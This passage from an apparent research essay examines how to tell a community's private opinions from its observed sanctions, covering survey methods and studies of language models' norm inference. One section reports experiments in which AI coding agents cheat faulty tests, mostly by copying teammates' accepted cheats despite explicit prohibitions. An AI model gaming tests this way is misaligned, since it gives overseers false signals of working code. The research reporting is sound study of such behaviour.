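- r is the observed sanction rate, meaning the share of chances that end in punishment;
- q is the share of members who privately disapprove of the conduct;
- d₁ is the rate at which these disapprovers punish it;
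- d₀ is the rate at which everyone else punishes it. These people are the tolerators, and their punishments are false enforcement.

A norm learner can observe r, but what the majority thinks depends on q. Here are three invented communities:

| Community | Disapprovers (q) | Their punishment rate (d₁) | Tolerators' punishment rate (d₀) | Observed rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 |
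| B | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 1/7 | 0 | 0.10 |

In community A, most people disapprove of the conduct and every punishment is sincere. In community B, three quarters of people accept the conduct, and five in eight punishments come from people who see nothing wrong with it. The observed punishment rate is 0.60 in both. A learner could estimate that rate to within about ten percentage points from 100 chances to punish, and to within about one from 10,000, but the more precise estimate would not help it tell the two communities apart.

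In C, 70% of members disapprove of the conduct but speak up only one time in seven. A learner that counts silence as approval, as Vinitsky and colleagues' classifier does, would record nine approvals for every disapproval. If it went by the majority, it would wrongly conclude that C accepts the conduct.

An observer who takes every sanction as sincere and every silence as acceptance implicitly assumes that d₁ = 1 and d₀ = 0, which makes q equal to r. The observer therefore estimates 60% disapproval in A and B and 10% in C. The estimate for A is too low but still correctly shows that a majority disapproves. The observer wrongly infers a prohibition in B and misses a real one in C.

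### What the record can rule out

Even a rough idea of how people punish narrows the possibilities, though often not by much. Suppose a developer is confident that tolerators punish at most half the time (d₀ ≤ 0.5). An observed rate of 0.60 then leaves q anywhere from 0.2 to 1. It is 0.2 if a fifth of people disapprove and always punish while the rest punish half the time, and 1 if everyone disapproves and punishes 60% of the time.

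The invented office is at the bottom of this range. Four of its twenty staff object to leaving at five, and twelve criticise people who do. If all four objectors are among the critics, then so are eight of the sixteen who tolerate it, so q = 0.2, d₁ = 1 and d₀ = 0.5.

More generally, if tolerators punish at a rate of at most m, and m is below r, then

q ≥ (r − m) / (1 − m)

With r = 0.60, the right-hand side is above one half only if m is below 0.2. So before concluding that most people disapprove, a developer would need good evidence from the community itself that tolerators punish less than a fifth of the time.

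A low sanction rate is even harder to interpret. With r = 0.10, as in C, the same assumption about tolerators allows any value of q from 0 to 1. To rule out a hidden majority, the developer has to know that disapprovers usually speak up. If they punish at least half the time, for example, q can't be more than 0.2. But most violations in the Athens subway experiment drew no rebuke, so assuming that people speak up this readily would often be a mistake.

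Records that identify who punished contain more information than punishment rates alone. Suppose each person in A and B has ten chances to punish. About a fifth of the people in A never do, because tolerators there don't punish at all. In B, a tolerator has only about a one in a thousand chance of never punishing. A learner that tracked individuals could therefore tell the two communities apart.

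Tracking individuals still couldn't show which group disapproves. In another community, 80% of people could accept the conduct but punish it three quarters of the time to look respectable, while the 20% who disapprove are too junior to say anything. Its record would match A's person by person. Tracking can sort people by how often they punish, but connecting those groups with opinions requires other evidence.

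### Anonymous channels

One source of evidence about private opinion is an anonymous channel, like a complaint form that doesn't record who filled it in. If people punish insincerely to protect their reputations, they have no reason to do it anonymously.

Suppose first that the channel removes false enforcement and changes nothing else. In A, the rate stays at 0.60. In B, it falls from 0.60 to 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225. The comparison then narrows q considerably:

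- In A, the rate doesn't fall, so all the punishments come from disapprovers and q must be at least 0.6.
- In B, q must be at least 0.225, because disapprovers can't punish more often than always. The fall of 0.375 equals (1 − q)·d₀, so tolerators must make up at least 0.375 of the community, and q can't be more than 0.625.
- If the developer also knows that d₀ is at most 0.5, then q in B can't be more than 0.25. The record alone allowed anything from 0.2 to 1, and the channel has narrowed this to between 0.225 and 0.25.

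Unfortunately, anonymity may also change how often people punish sincerely, because it can encourage those who were afraid of retaliation. If C's disapprovers used an anonymous form 60% of the time, the rate there would rise from 0.10 to 0.42. In the office where senior staff take credit for juniors' work, such a form might produce the first complaints.

But anonymity can also discourage sincere critics. Some may want the offender to know who objects, or may enjoy being seen to stand up for a rule. Others may not bother with a form. If A's disapprovers punished only 28% of the time through the anonymous channel, A's punishment rate would fall to about 0.224. A developer who assumed that the channel removed only false enforcement would then mistake A for B. People with a grudge can also use an anonymous form to make insincere complaints of a different kind.

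In Willer and colleagues' wine-tasting experiment, participants marked down the dissenter only when others could see the grades they gave, as we'd expect if anonymity removes false enforcement. Hendry's *Small-group Conformity and Political Attitudes* compared what people said in private about equality between social groups with what they said in front of a group that disagreed with them. People who had privately expressed an inegalitarian view were more likely to give way to the group, while those who had privately expressed an egalitarian view mostly held firm.

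So pressure can distort one side's answers and leave the other side's almost unchanged. Applying a single correction for social pressure to everyone would be wrong for both sides. Hendry also points out that people who change their answer in front of a group may have changed their mind. Asking them a third time, again in private, would help show whether they were persuaded or pretending.

Private answers aren't free from pressure either. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three reasons people misreport in surveys: they may fear material consequences such as losing a job, worry about what others will think, or not want to admit something to themselves. Anonymity can help with the first two but not the third.

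Anonymity helps only if people believe in it. Bursztyn and colleagues' review cites research showing that postcode, sex and date of birth can together identify 87% of Americans. In an office of twenty, a complaint that mentions a particular Tuesday could identify the person who made it. Repeated assurances of anonymity may backfire by making the question seem dangerous.

### List experiments

Some surveys protect people by making it almost impossible to work out what any one person answered. Political scientists' favourite method of this kind is the list experiment, in which researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. The first group reads four harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The second group reads the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I think it is wrong to leave work at five". Respondents in both groups say how many statements are true for them, without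 saying which.

If the first group averages 2.1 and the second group averages 2.7, the sensitive statement should account for the difference of 0.6. An estimated 60% of people therefore think leaving at five is wrong.

The harmless statements also add a lot of noise. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in their counts, the standard error of the difference is

√(1²/500 + 1²/500) ≈ 0.063

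The usual 95% margin is about twice this, or plus or minus 12 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 72%, so even 1,000 people aren't enough to establish that most people object. A direct question to the same 1,000 people would have a margin of about three points, if they answered honestly. For the office, with ten people in each group, the list experiment's margin would be about 88 points, which is too wide to be useful.

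Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, made the same comparison using typical values from real list experiments. With 2,000 people, the list experiment's variance was about 14 times that of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to match the direct question's precision. A direct question with a few dishonest answers can therefore come closer to the truth than a list experiment with honest ones. According to the corrected figures in *Errata*, a note on the paper, a list experiment with 1,000 people is the better choice only if dishonest answers shift the direct result by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people, the threshold is 3.9 points.

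Researchers can reduce the noise by having everyone answer two lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, which cuts the variance by about half. They can also reduce it by choosing harmless statements that are rarely true of the same person. This protects privacy too, because someone who says that all five statements are true reveals their view of the sensitive one.

The method also assumes that people count honestly and that adding the sensitive statement doesn't change how they count the others. Researchers can test the result directly only where records show the truth about each person. Bursztyn and colleagues' review found just two tests of this kind, one on tax evasion by Ugandan firms and one on voting. In both, the list experiment was less accurate than a direct question. Some of the Ugandan respondents apparently misunderstood the task and falsely admitted to evasion, while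 some people in the voting study seem to have given a plausible number without counting.

These tests concern behaviour. No record exists of what people privately think is right, so nobody can check a list experiment about attitudes in this way.

### Do people hide their political opinions?

Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments on sensitive subjects, conducted through 2017, with direct questions. The differences were typically smaller than ten percentage points. One of the largest was in support for authoritarian governments. In 21 studies where researchers expected people to exaggerate their support, direct questions produced figures 14 points higher on average. Blair and colleagues were surprised to find almost no difference for racial, religious and anti-gay prejudice. One explanation they consider is that list experiments don't give people the protection researchers intend.

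An average difference near zero can also conceal errors that cancel out. If some people hide their opposition to a rule from their bosses, and others hide their support for it from their friends, direct answers could give the right total even though many people are lying. Blair and colleagues note that nearly all the studies they reviewed assumed that everyone would distort their answers in the same direction.

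In January 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues asked Russians how many politicians on a list they supported, but not which ones. People who saw three names supported 1.11 of them on average, and people who saw the same names plus Vladimir Putin supported 1.92. The difference implied that 81% supported Putin, close to the 86% who said they did when interviewers asked directly. The researchers concluded that his popularity was mostly real.

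In *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023) report repeating the experiment between 2020 and 2022 and finding much larger differences. They don't conclude that Russians had started hiding their opposition, because of the results of placebo experiments on politicians whom Russians have little reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

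| Support for | Direct question | List experiment | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| Castro, 2015 | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| Putin, June 2021 | 69% | 46% or 48%, depending on the list | 23 or 21 |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 40% | 14 |

In June 2021, support for Brezhnev seemed to fall by as much as support for Putin when people could answer indirectly. Brezhnev died in 1982, so Russians were probably not as afraid to admit disliking him. Frye and colleagues think artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount list items that gets worse as lists get longer, more likely explains the drop. A developer who had run only the Putin experiment would have reported more than twenty points of preference falsification and might have been completely wrong.

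The researchers also asked about the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in early 2021, when he had just returned to Russia and gone to prison, so his supporters had good reason to keep quiet. But two of the three list experiments put his support within a point of the direct figure, and the third put it five points lower. If fear explained the Putin results, people would have to be hiding their dislike of Putin, Castro and Brezhnev while speaking openly about Navalny. If people instead undercount long lists, Navalny's true support was probably higher than both the direct and list estimates.

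Frye and colleagues judge that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls indicated, but they don't rule out some falsification. The placebo results are also too noisy to settle this. In June 2022, the gap for Putin was seven points larger than the gap for Castro, give or take about twelve points. When the experiment used statements about daily life in place of politicians, the gap was 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro.

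Researchers also disagree about China, where list experiments have found anything from no concealed opposition to Communist Party rule to a gap of more than 25 points. Part of the disagreement is about whether respondents trust the survey. If they think the government can see what they type, they won't answer honestly even in a list experiment, and the largest gaps could be underestimates. Those gaps could instead be overestimates if respondents undercount the items on the list.

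The developer of a norm learner should test any method of measuring private opinion on rules that nobody has reason to lie about. If a list experiment finds that 20% of staff secretly reject a rule about labelling their lunch, the same result for staying until six is weak evidence of hidden disagreement.

### Randomised response

Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, uses chance to protect respondents. In one version, each person tosses a coin in private, then answers truthfully if it lands heads or says "yes" regardless of the truth if it lands tails. A "yes" therefore reveals little about the person who gave it.

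Suppose 100 people answer the question "Do you think it is all right to leave at five?" and 20 say "no". About 50 people should have got heads, and all the "no" answers must come from them. That leaves about 30 of those 50 who said "yes", so the estimate is 60%. In general, if s is the share of people who say "yes", the estimate is 2s − 1.

With 1,000 people, the margin of error for an estimate of 60% is about five points, compared with twelve for a list experiment of the same size. For the twenty office staff, the margin is still around 35 points.

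The coin flip protects people who say "yes", so the question has to be worded so that "yes" is the risky answer. In the office, the risky opinion is that leaving at five is all right. If the question were whether leaving at five is wrong, someone who thought it was all right would have to say "no" to be honest, and everyone would know that the coin flip hadn't required that answer.

The method fails if people don't follow the coin. Someone who thinks leaving at five is wrong, and who gets tails, may refuse to give an answer they disagree with. If ten of the fifty people with tails say "no", the total number of "no" answers rises from 20 to 30 and the estimate falls from 60% to 40%, which makes the majority view look like a minority view. If more than half of all respondents say "no", the estimate is below zero.

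On average, randomised response gets more people to admit to stigmatised behaviour, by about 11 points according to a meta-analysis that Bursztyn and colleagues cite. But when they looked at studies that could check each person's answer against a record, the results varied enormously and were often poor, and some estimates were negative. In one set of experiments, more than 79% of participants said they fully understood the instructions, but fewer than 23% trusted the method to keep them anonymous. An unusual procedure, such as tossing a coin before answering, may itself make people suspicious because harmless questions don't need one.

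Still, the simplest question is not always the best one for developers to use. In the Ugandan tax study, 85% of the firms that had evaded tax denied it when asked directly. Blair and colleagues suggest a way to judge this risk beforehand. They argue that people distort their answers only if they have an audience in mind, think it could learn or guess what they said, believe it prefers a particular answer, and expect to suffer for giving another. An employer who wants honest answers about closing time may do better to remove one of these conditions, for instance by having an outside organisation keep the answers, than to hand out coins.

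### Rewarding honest answers

Another approach is to ask each person two questions: what they think, and what they expect other people to say. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a scoring rule in 2004, called the Bayesian truth serum, that uses the second answer to reward honesty in the first. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, give the score for an answer as

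score = log (share of people who gave the answer / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. An answer scores well if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than the group predicted.

The rule works because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence about others. Suppose office staff who accept leaving at five each guess that 25% of colleagues agree with them, while objectors guess that only 15% accept it. An accepter who knows how both sides think will expect the average prediction to be about 17%, which is lower than the 25% she believes to be true, so she expects "acceptable" to be surprisingly common. By the same reasoning, an objector expects "wrong" to be surprisingly common, so both expect to score best by telling the truth.

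Pluralistic ignorance doesn't necessarily break the method. The accepters greatly underestimate how many of the staff agree with them, but their estimate is still higher than the objectors'. If everyone answers honestly, "acceptable" scores well because 80% of the staff choose it, far more than anyone predicted. But if the jokes at five o'clock lead both sides to make the same guess, people's own opinions tell them nothing about which answer will be surprisingly common, and they no longer have an incentive to be honest.

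Weaver and Prelec tested the rule with a questionnaire about which names and terms people recognised. A third of the items didn't exist, so anyone who claimed to recognise them was wrong. The first experiment had 133 participants. Some were told that the third with the best truth-serum scores would get $25, and others that a random third would. Some also earned ten cents for every item they claimed to recognise. People with the truth-serum incentive claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones, even when they could earn money by exaggerating.

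The participants didn't need to understand the formula. In this experiment, the researchers told them that an MIT professor had invented it and that it rewarded honesty. In another experiment, people got no explanation but still claimed to recognise fewer made-up items as the survey went on. The truth serum also worked better than asking people to sign an oath.

In a later experiment with ratings on opinion scales, the method changed people's answers, but a preregistered replication found no significant effect. Claiming to know a non-existent philosopher is also very different from contradicting your boss, and a chance of winning $25 is unlikely to persuade someone who thinks they could lose a promotion by answering honestly.

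The theory also assumes that each person expects the others to be honest. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that the scoring rule has other equilibria, meaning other patterns of answers in which nobody would gain by being the only one to answer differently. This matters particularly for unpopular norms, because if an accepter expects everyone else to repeat the official view in the survey, the reasoning that made honesty her best choice no longer applies.

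### "Surprisingly popular" answers

Prelec and colleagues later used the same comparison to choose between answers, without paying anyone to be honest. They ask people to answer a question and predict how others will answer it, then pick the answer that is more popular than people predicted. MIT News reported that this method reduced errors by 21.3% compared with a simple majority vote, on subjects such as US state capitals, skin diagnoses and the prices of artworks.

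On factual questions, the method relies on informed people often knowing about a common mistake. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania also know that many others will say Philadelphia. People who say Philadelphia usually expect nearly everyone to agree. So "Philadelphia" gets a smaller share of the votes than predicted, even if it wins.

Comparing people's survey answers with their predictions of how others will answer can sometimes reveal what a community really thinks. Suppose that only half of the office's sixteen accepters answer a survey honestly. Eight people then say leaving at five is acceptable, and twelve say it is wrong. The typical prediction is that five people will say it is acceptable, so "acceptable" is surprisingly popular, and in this case it is also the true majority view.

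But the method can also pick a minority view. If 30% of people in another office honestly support a rule and their colleagues expect only 20% to support it, support is the surprisingly popular answer even though 70% oppose the rule. A surprising result shows that people underestimated how many would give an answer, not that those who gave the other answer were lying. If everyone answers a question about opinion honestly, a developer only needs to count the answers.

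Survey researchers sometimes ask people only about their friends or colleagues because they expect people to be franker about others than about themselves. Bursztyn and colleagues report that this method has improved election forecasts, but they warn against using it where pluralistic ignorance is likely. In the office example, the method would lead researchers to estimate that fifteen of the twenty staff object to leaving at five.

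### The Krupka–Weber task

For some purposes, a developer wants that estimate. A new employee needs to know both how colleagues will react and what they privately think. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber designed a task that measures such shared expectations. Participants read about a situation and rate how socially appropriate each possible action is. They earn money if their rating matches the one most other participants chose.

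In the office, each of the sixteen accepters would do best to ignore their own opinion. They believe most colleagues object to leaving at five, so they would expect the others to rate it "inappropriate" and would choose the same rating. Nearly everyone would choose this rating and collect the money. The ratings would accurately measure the perceived norm, but they would be the opposite of what most of the staff think.

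Weaver and Prelec criticise using this kind of scoring to elicit opinions, because it rewards people for hiding their view when they suspect they are in the minority. Krupka and Weber's task uses the same incentive deliberately. This is a problem only if a developer interprets the answers as private attitudes.

The task also has problems as a measure of the perceived norm. Participants may coordinate on the most obvious answer, such as the one given by the law or the staff handbook, even if nobody thinks colleagues care about it. The result also depends on whom they have to match. A junior employee might give one answer to match other juniors and another to match the whole firm. In the office where the founder orders everyone to criticise early leavers, all the staff know that nobody means it. The task's instructions don't determine whether they would agree on "inappropriate", which is the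 official position, or "appropriate", which is what they all think.

A developer can avoid confusing people's own opinions with what they expect of others by running the task alongside a confidential opinion survey. If the survey finds that 80% of people accept some conduct and the task finds that people expect one another to condemn it, the developer has measured both. The sanction record can't provide either measurement by itself.

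### Combining a survey with the record

A good estimate of q also makes the sanction record itself more informative. If more people punish than disapprove, some of the punishment must be insincere, and the equation gives a minimum for how much:

d₀ ≥ (r − q) / (1 − q)

In B, with r = 0.60 and q = 0.25, tolerators must punish at least 47% of the time. Even an imprecise survey can show that tolerators often punish. If a list experiment put q at 0.25 with a margin of error of twelve points, q could be as high as 0.37, and tolerators would still have to punish more than a third of the time.

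If fewer people punish than disapprove, the equation implies that disapprovers speak up at most r/q of the time, which in C is one time in seven. A developer who found such a low figure would know not to treat silence in that community as consent, at least for that kind of conduct.

A survey can't always show that the punishments are sincere. Suppose it correctly finds that 80% of people in A disapprove. The record would also fit a community where the disapprovers punish half the time and the tolerators always punish, in which case a third of the punishments would be insincere. A learner could still report the majority view correctly, but if it inferred each person's opinion from their criticism, it would be wrong about a fifth of the community.

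These calculations also assume that the survey and the record cover the same people and the same conduct. A firm's messages might span five years, during which half the staff have left, while the survey covers only current employees. People who write a lot of messages have more chances to punish, so the record gives their habits more weight. Even a slight difference in wording matters, because an employee may accept leaving at five on a quiet Friday but object to it on the day before a deadline. If the survey question is about the first case and the jokes are about the second, the equation will indicate false enforcement even if everyone is sincere.

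## Do language models learn the public norm or private opinion?

Language models learn from text that contains evidence of both public norms and private opinion, but nobody seems to have tested directly whether models can tell the two apart. Several recent studies cover part of the question and give some idea of where models go wrong.

### What a decisive test would need

A decisive test needs a real community where researchers have recorded the sanctions and measured private attitudes, and where the two disagree. If the invented office were real, researchers could ask a model three separate questions about it:

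- What will happen to someone who leaves at five? (They will probably hear a joke about half days.)
- How many of the twenty staff think leaving at five is wrong? (Four.)
- How many do the staff think would call it wrong? (Fifteen.)

A model that had learned only the public norm would badly misestimate the number of objectors, probably putting it between twelve and fifteen.

The researchers would also need a second community, with the same sanctions but sincere critics. Otherwise a model that always answered "people are more tolerant than they sound" would be right about the office by luck. They would have to keep the survey results out of the model's training data, so that it couldn't just repeat them.

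A brief search found no study that meets these conditions. The closest ones measure private opinion without sanctions, ask people to imagine the sanctions, or invent a community.

### Predicting what people think others think

The climate survey of 125 countries provides part of such a test, because it measured both people's willingness to give 1% of their income and their guesses about others' willingness. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick to predict the average guess in each country. Newer models have since replaced all four.

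When the prompt gave only the country's name, Gemini's predictions differed from people's guesses about others' willingness by 13 percentage points on average, and the other three models' by between 7.6 and 9. In the average country, actual willingness was almost 29 points higher than people guessed. The models' predictions were therefore much closer to perceived opinion than to private opinion.

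The models' answers fit the question, which was about perceived opinion, but a model would give the same answers if it wrongly believed that only about 43% of people were willing to pay and that everyone knew it. To check for this mistake, researchers would have to ask the same models about actual willingness too, again giving only the country's name, but this would take little effort.

Some prompts included the true share of people willing to pay. This helped Claude and Llama, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini moved their predictions too far towards that private figure. The fullest prompt also warned that the question was about people's beliefs about others' willingness, not their actual willingness. GPT-4o mini and Gemini still predicted gaps between the two of about 15 and 14 points, roughly half the real size, while Claude predicted 27 and Llama 24. So some models mix up private and perceived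 opinion even when the prompt includes the private figure.

The survey's results came out in February 2024, so some of the models might have seen them in training. GPT-4o mini's training data reportedly ends in October 2023, so memorization probably explains little of its accuracy (an error of 9 points). All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in those where fewer people use the internet. Developers have the least reason to trust a model's estimates of opinion in these countries, which often also have the fewest surveys to check them against.

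In *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) had four models play students answering Prentice and Miller's questions about their own comfort with drinking and the typical student's. The models scored between 0.75 and 0.88 out of 1 for similarity to the human results when they had no information about the student they were playing, and between 0.81 and 0.91 when they first built a personality for each student.

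These scores are less impressive than they look because each component is 1 minus the error divided by the largest possible error. The real students' ratings of themselves and of the average student differed by about 1.7 points on an eleven-point scale, so a simulation with no difference between the two ratings could still score about 0.83 on that comparison.

Liu and colleagues, who had rebuilt the survey that Deng and colleagues used, applied a stricter standard. They checked whether simulated answers led to the same statistical conclusions as human answers in twelve classic studies, including Prentice and Miller's. Individual models averaged about 0.40 out of 1, and the best combination of model and prompt reached 0.53. The models could usually identify the studies but still failed to reproduce them. A model that can explain pluralistic ignorance may not account for it when predicting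 people's answers.

### Models expect more punishment than people do

None of these studies involves sanctions. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked how people react when someone breaks a norm. Their benchmark, NormReact, contains 450 everyday situations drawn from an earlier dataset of moral dilemmas and rules of thumb. An example of this kind of situation is a coworker taking credit for someone else's work.

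Rai and colleagues recruited 871 raters, who each read three situations and judged how wrong the conduct was, how the people involved would feel and what observers would do. They could choose from eight reactions: doing nothing, gossiping, confronting the offender verbally, confronting the offender physically, informing an authority, staying away, praising and celebrating. They answered separately for three groups of observers.

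| Observer | Does nothing | Confronts the offender |
|---|---|---|
| Family and close friends | 22% | 35% |
| Coworkers, acquaintances and distant friends | 38% | 12.5% |
| Strangers | 60% | 8% |

The raters found 73% of the situations morally wrong, so they must often have expected strangers to stay silent about conduct they themselves condemned.

Six models then answered the same questions. Three were leading commercial models at the time (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus), and three were smaller models that anyone can download. All six predicted too much punishment. The smaller models were especially prone to predict gossip, overestimating it by up to 66% for coworkers and acquaintances. The commercial models and one of the smaller ones predicted that strangers would do nothing more often than people closer to the offender would, but predictions about strangers were still the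 least accurate.

GPT-5.2 and Gemini rated the situations about as wrong as people did, and Claude rated them less wrong, so more severe judgments of the conduct don't fully explain the models' harshness. A model can have a reasonable idea of what people disapprove of and still exaggerate how much they punish it. The scheduling assistant in the office makes almost the opposite mistake, since it is right about the jokes but wrong about what people think.

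Rai and colleagues also asked people and models what observers *should* do. They suggest that a difference between the "would" and "should" answers can be a sign of pluralistic ignorance about enforcement. Suppose most people in a firm say that colleagues would criticise someone for leaving at five, but should say nothing. Each person may expect criticism that few of the others think is right, and that perhaps few would make. The most revealing difference in NormReact was over gossip: raters expected observers to gossip but didn't think they should.

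Such a difference can show that people expect enforcement they don't support, but it doesn't prove that their expectation is mistaken. People may disapprove of gossip and still be right to expect it. In the office, someone who answered "they would make a joke, but they shouldn't" would be correctly predicting what twelve of the twenty staff do. To show that people misperceive enforcement, researchers would also need to know how often observers actually react.

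When the question changed from "would" to "should", the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. One of these models might therefore advise an employee to confront a colleague over behaviour that most people would let go. Rai and colleagues also worry that such answers could make users think their communities are harsher than they are.

The human answers are only expectations, because nobody watched what observers did. Rai and colleagues point out that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. If the raters did so too, the models are even further from reality than the results suggest. But people may underestimate reactions they rarely see, such as gossip about themselves, in which case the models may be closer to the truth than they appear. The study covered only American norms.

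Rai and colleagues suggest three explanations for why the models are so punitive, but they didn't test any of them. Training text may contain more outrage than everyday restraint, later training may reward decisive answers, and safety policies may push models to condemn bad behaviour. Only the first explanation would mean that models have absorbed a distorted public record. Comparing models before and after later training would help separate the causes, but all six models in the study had already gone through it.

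### Simulated groups that hide their opinions

In a simulated community, researchers can decide what each member privately thinks and then see what the members say. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) used language models to simulate groups of 20 people discussing a policy, such as a return to the office five days a week. In each group, 16 agents were given a private view against the policy and 4 a view in favour. YS ran 100 scenarios with each of eight models.

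Each agent first stated its view in private. The group then held two rounds of discussion, with eight randomly chosen speakers in each. Depending on the model, between 64% and 94% of dissenting agents conformed in public. Conformity was highest in scenarios about social relationships and work, and lowest in scenarios about politics. It hardly depended on who was behind the policy, and a casual remark from a few peers produced about as much conformity as an order from those in charge.

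These figures probably overstate how readily the agents hid their views without prompting. The prompts told dissenters that most others seemed to support the policy, and asked them to share their thoughts "while fitting in". YS also counted neutral remarks as conformity. In the office example, this would group people who say nothing about leaving at five with people who make insincere jokes about it, although only the jokes are false sanctions. YS scored the discussions with a keyword search, which doesn't seem to have inflated the results. People who read a sample of the discussions agreed with the keyword scores 82% of the time and found more conformity than the search did.

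YS then removed both the statement about what others thought and the instruction to fit in. Conformity now ranged from 52% to 92% across models. It fell from 92% to 52% for Llama 3.3 70B, barely changed for Kimi-K2.7, and rose from 79% to 89% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. YS concludes that conformity emerges from the interaction itself. That may be partly true, but the standard prompt also described each agent's opinion as its "private belief", which hints that the agent should keep it private. A fairer test would tell the agents what they believe without calling it private.

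The agents also never learned their opinions from anything, so the experiment can't show whether a model trained on a community's text picks up its public norm or its private views. But one smaller result comes close to the decisive test. After the discussion, YS asked dissenting agents what share of the group privately opposed the policy. The right answer was 80%. GPT-4o mini's average estimate was 66%, and GPT-4o's was 49%. (The figures for a third model, Kimi-K2.7, contradict each other.)

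The agents estimated more opposition than they had heard expressed. In the main experiment, only about 13% of GPT-4o's dissenters openly opposed the policy, or roughly 10% of the whole group. An agent that counted only open opposition would have estimated that 10%, and one that fully accounted for conformity would have estimated 80%. GPT-4o's average estimate was about halfway between the two. For GPT-4o mini, about 29% of the group openly opposed the policy, and the estimate was again well above that.

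So the agents didn't take the discussion entirely at face value. But each agent that gave an estimate was itself a dissenter, and may have assumed that others were like it rather than inferred that they were pretending. Testing a model that read the transcript without an assigned opinion would give a clearer answer, particularly if the model also read transcripts from groups whose members meant what they said.

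YS also tested whether one honest dissenter could change the discussion. After the first two rounds, YS added a message with serious concerns about the policy and the question "Am I really the only one who feels this way?" The group then talked for two more rounds. YS counted a cascade if open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points. Cascades occurred in 48% of the scenarios with GPT-4o, in 26% or fewer with each of the other models, and never with Kimi-K2.7.

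YS tried two stronger messages with four of the models. The results for the two that responded most were:

| Message from the dissenter | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| "I have concerns. Am I the only one?" | 48% | 9% |
| Several people have privately told me they agree | 64% | 47% |
| An anonymous poll found that 80% of us oppose this | 25% | 36% |

The poll showed the agents exactly what the group thought, so it should have worked best if they were keeping quiet only because they had misjudged one another. For GPT-4o, it worked worse than one person's doubts. Something other than mistaken beliefs must have kept these agents quiet, perhaps the instruction to fit in.

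YS warns that simulated societies may look more stable than real ones. The choice of model alone also changed the rate of conformity by up to 30 points, which matters for anyone testing a norm learner on a simulated community.

### Copying what a team accepts

AI agents that work in teams often see labels showing which of their teammates' work passed and which failed, and these labels are a real sanction record. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how such labels affect cheating. The agents had to solve programming problems that each included a faulty test, so no correct program could pass. They could report the fault, submit correct code that failed, or cheat, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions explicitly prohibited this.

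In the main experiments, 7% of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated when they worked alone. When agents could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when they could see only honest work. Here, unlike in the berry field with the "altar", the sanctions conflicted with the official rule, and most agents followed the sanctions. But models differed a lot. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in all of them.

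Disapproval had less influence than approval. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Warnings from honest teammates worked much better if they came before any approval. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, and 82% if the record showed it as accepted.

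Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may just show agents a method that works. There is evidence for both:

- Among agents working alone, 44% cheated after reading a sentence that said code was accepted if it passed the visible tests, even though they had no cheat to copy. Only 6% of agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated. This supports permission.
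- Most agents copied a cheat even if the record said it had been rejected. Since every honest solution failed the faulty test, the cheat was still useful to anyone who wanted to pass. This supports the idea that the agents were learning a method.

These experiments test imitation and provide little evidence about whether models can infer private attitudes. An automatic check assigned most of the labels, so an "accepted" label usually didn't come from a person who might secretly disapprove. The agents may also have understood that the people who wrote the instructions didn't want them to cheat. Among GPT-4.1 agents, 80% still cheated when given a note that the record only described what teammates had done, compared with 86% without the note.

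A norm learner can infer a community's private opinion correctly and still act against it. An assistant might correctly work out that seventeen of the twenty office staff object to taking credit for juniors' work, and still help a manager do it because the record contains several unpunished examples. Asking a model what a community thinks is therefore not enough to predict how the model will behave there.

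### Are human ratings sanctions at all?

Developers also train models on human ratings. A low rating is a sanction only if the rater disapproves of something. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings don't express a real preference. Some raters have no view and answer because the task requires it, some make up a view on the spot that changes with the wording or context, and some misread the task.

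One rater saw the same exchange three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In it, a user wrote "Hello", and the AI replied with a greeting and an offer of help. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, someone gave 100 to one request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to another that meant the same thing.

Such cases are extreme, but smaller inconsistencies are common. In the first dataset, when one person rated nearly identical material twice, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points about 20% of the time. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 inconsistent cases in which the text was identical. They attributed 57% to raters having no view and 32% to raters forming a view on the spot. These percentages cover only inconsistent cases, so they don't mean that most ratings are meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that many raters have stable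 preferences, especially when one answer is clearly better.

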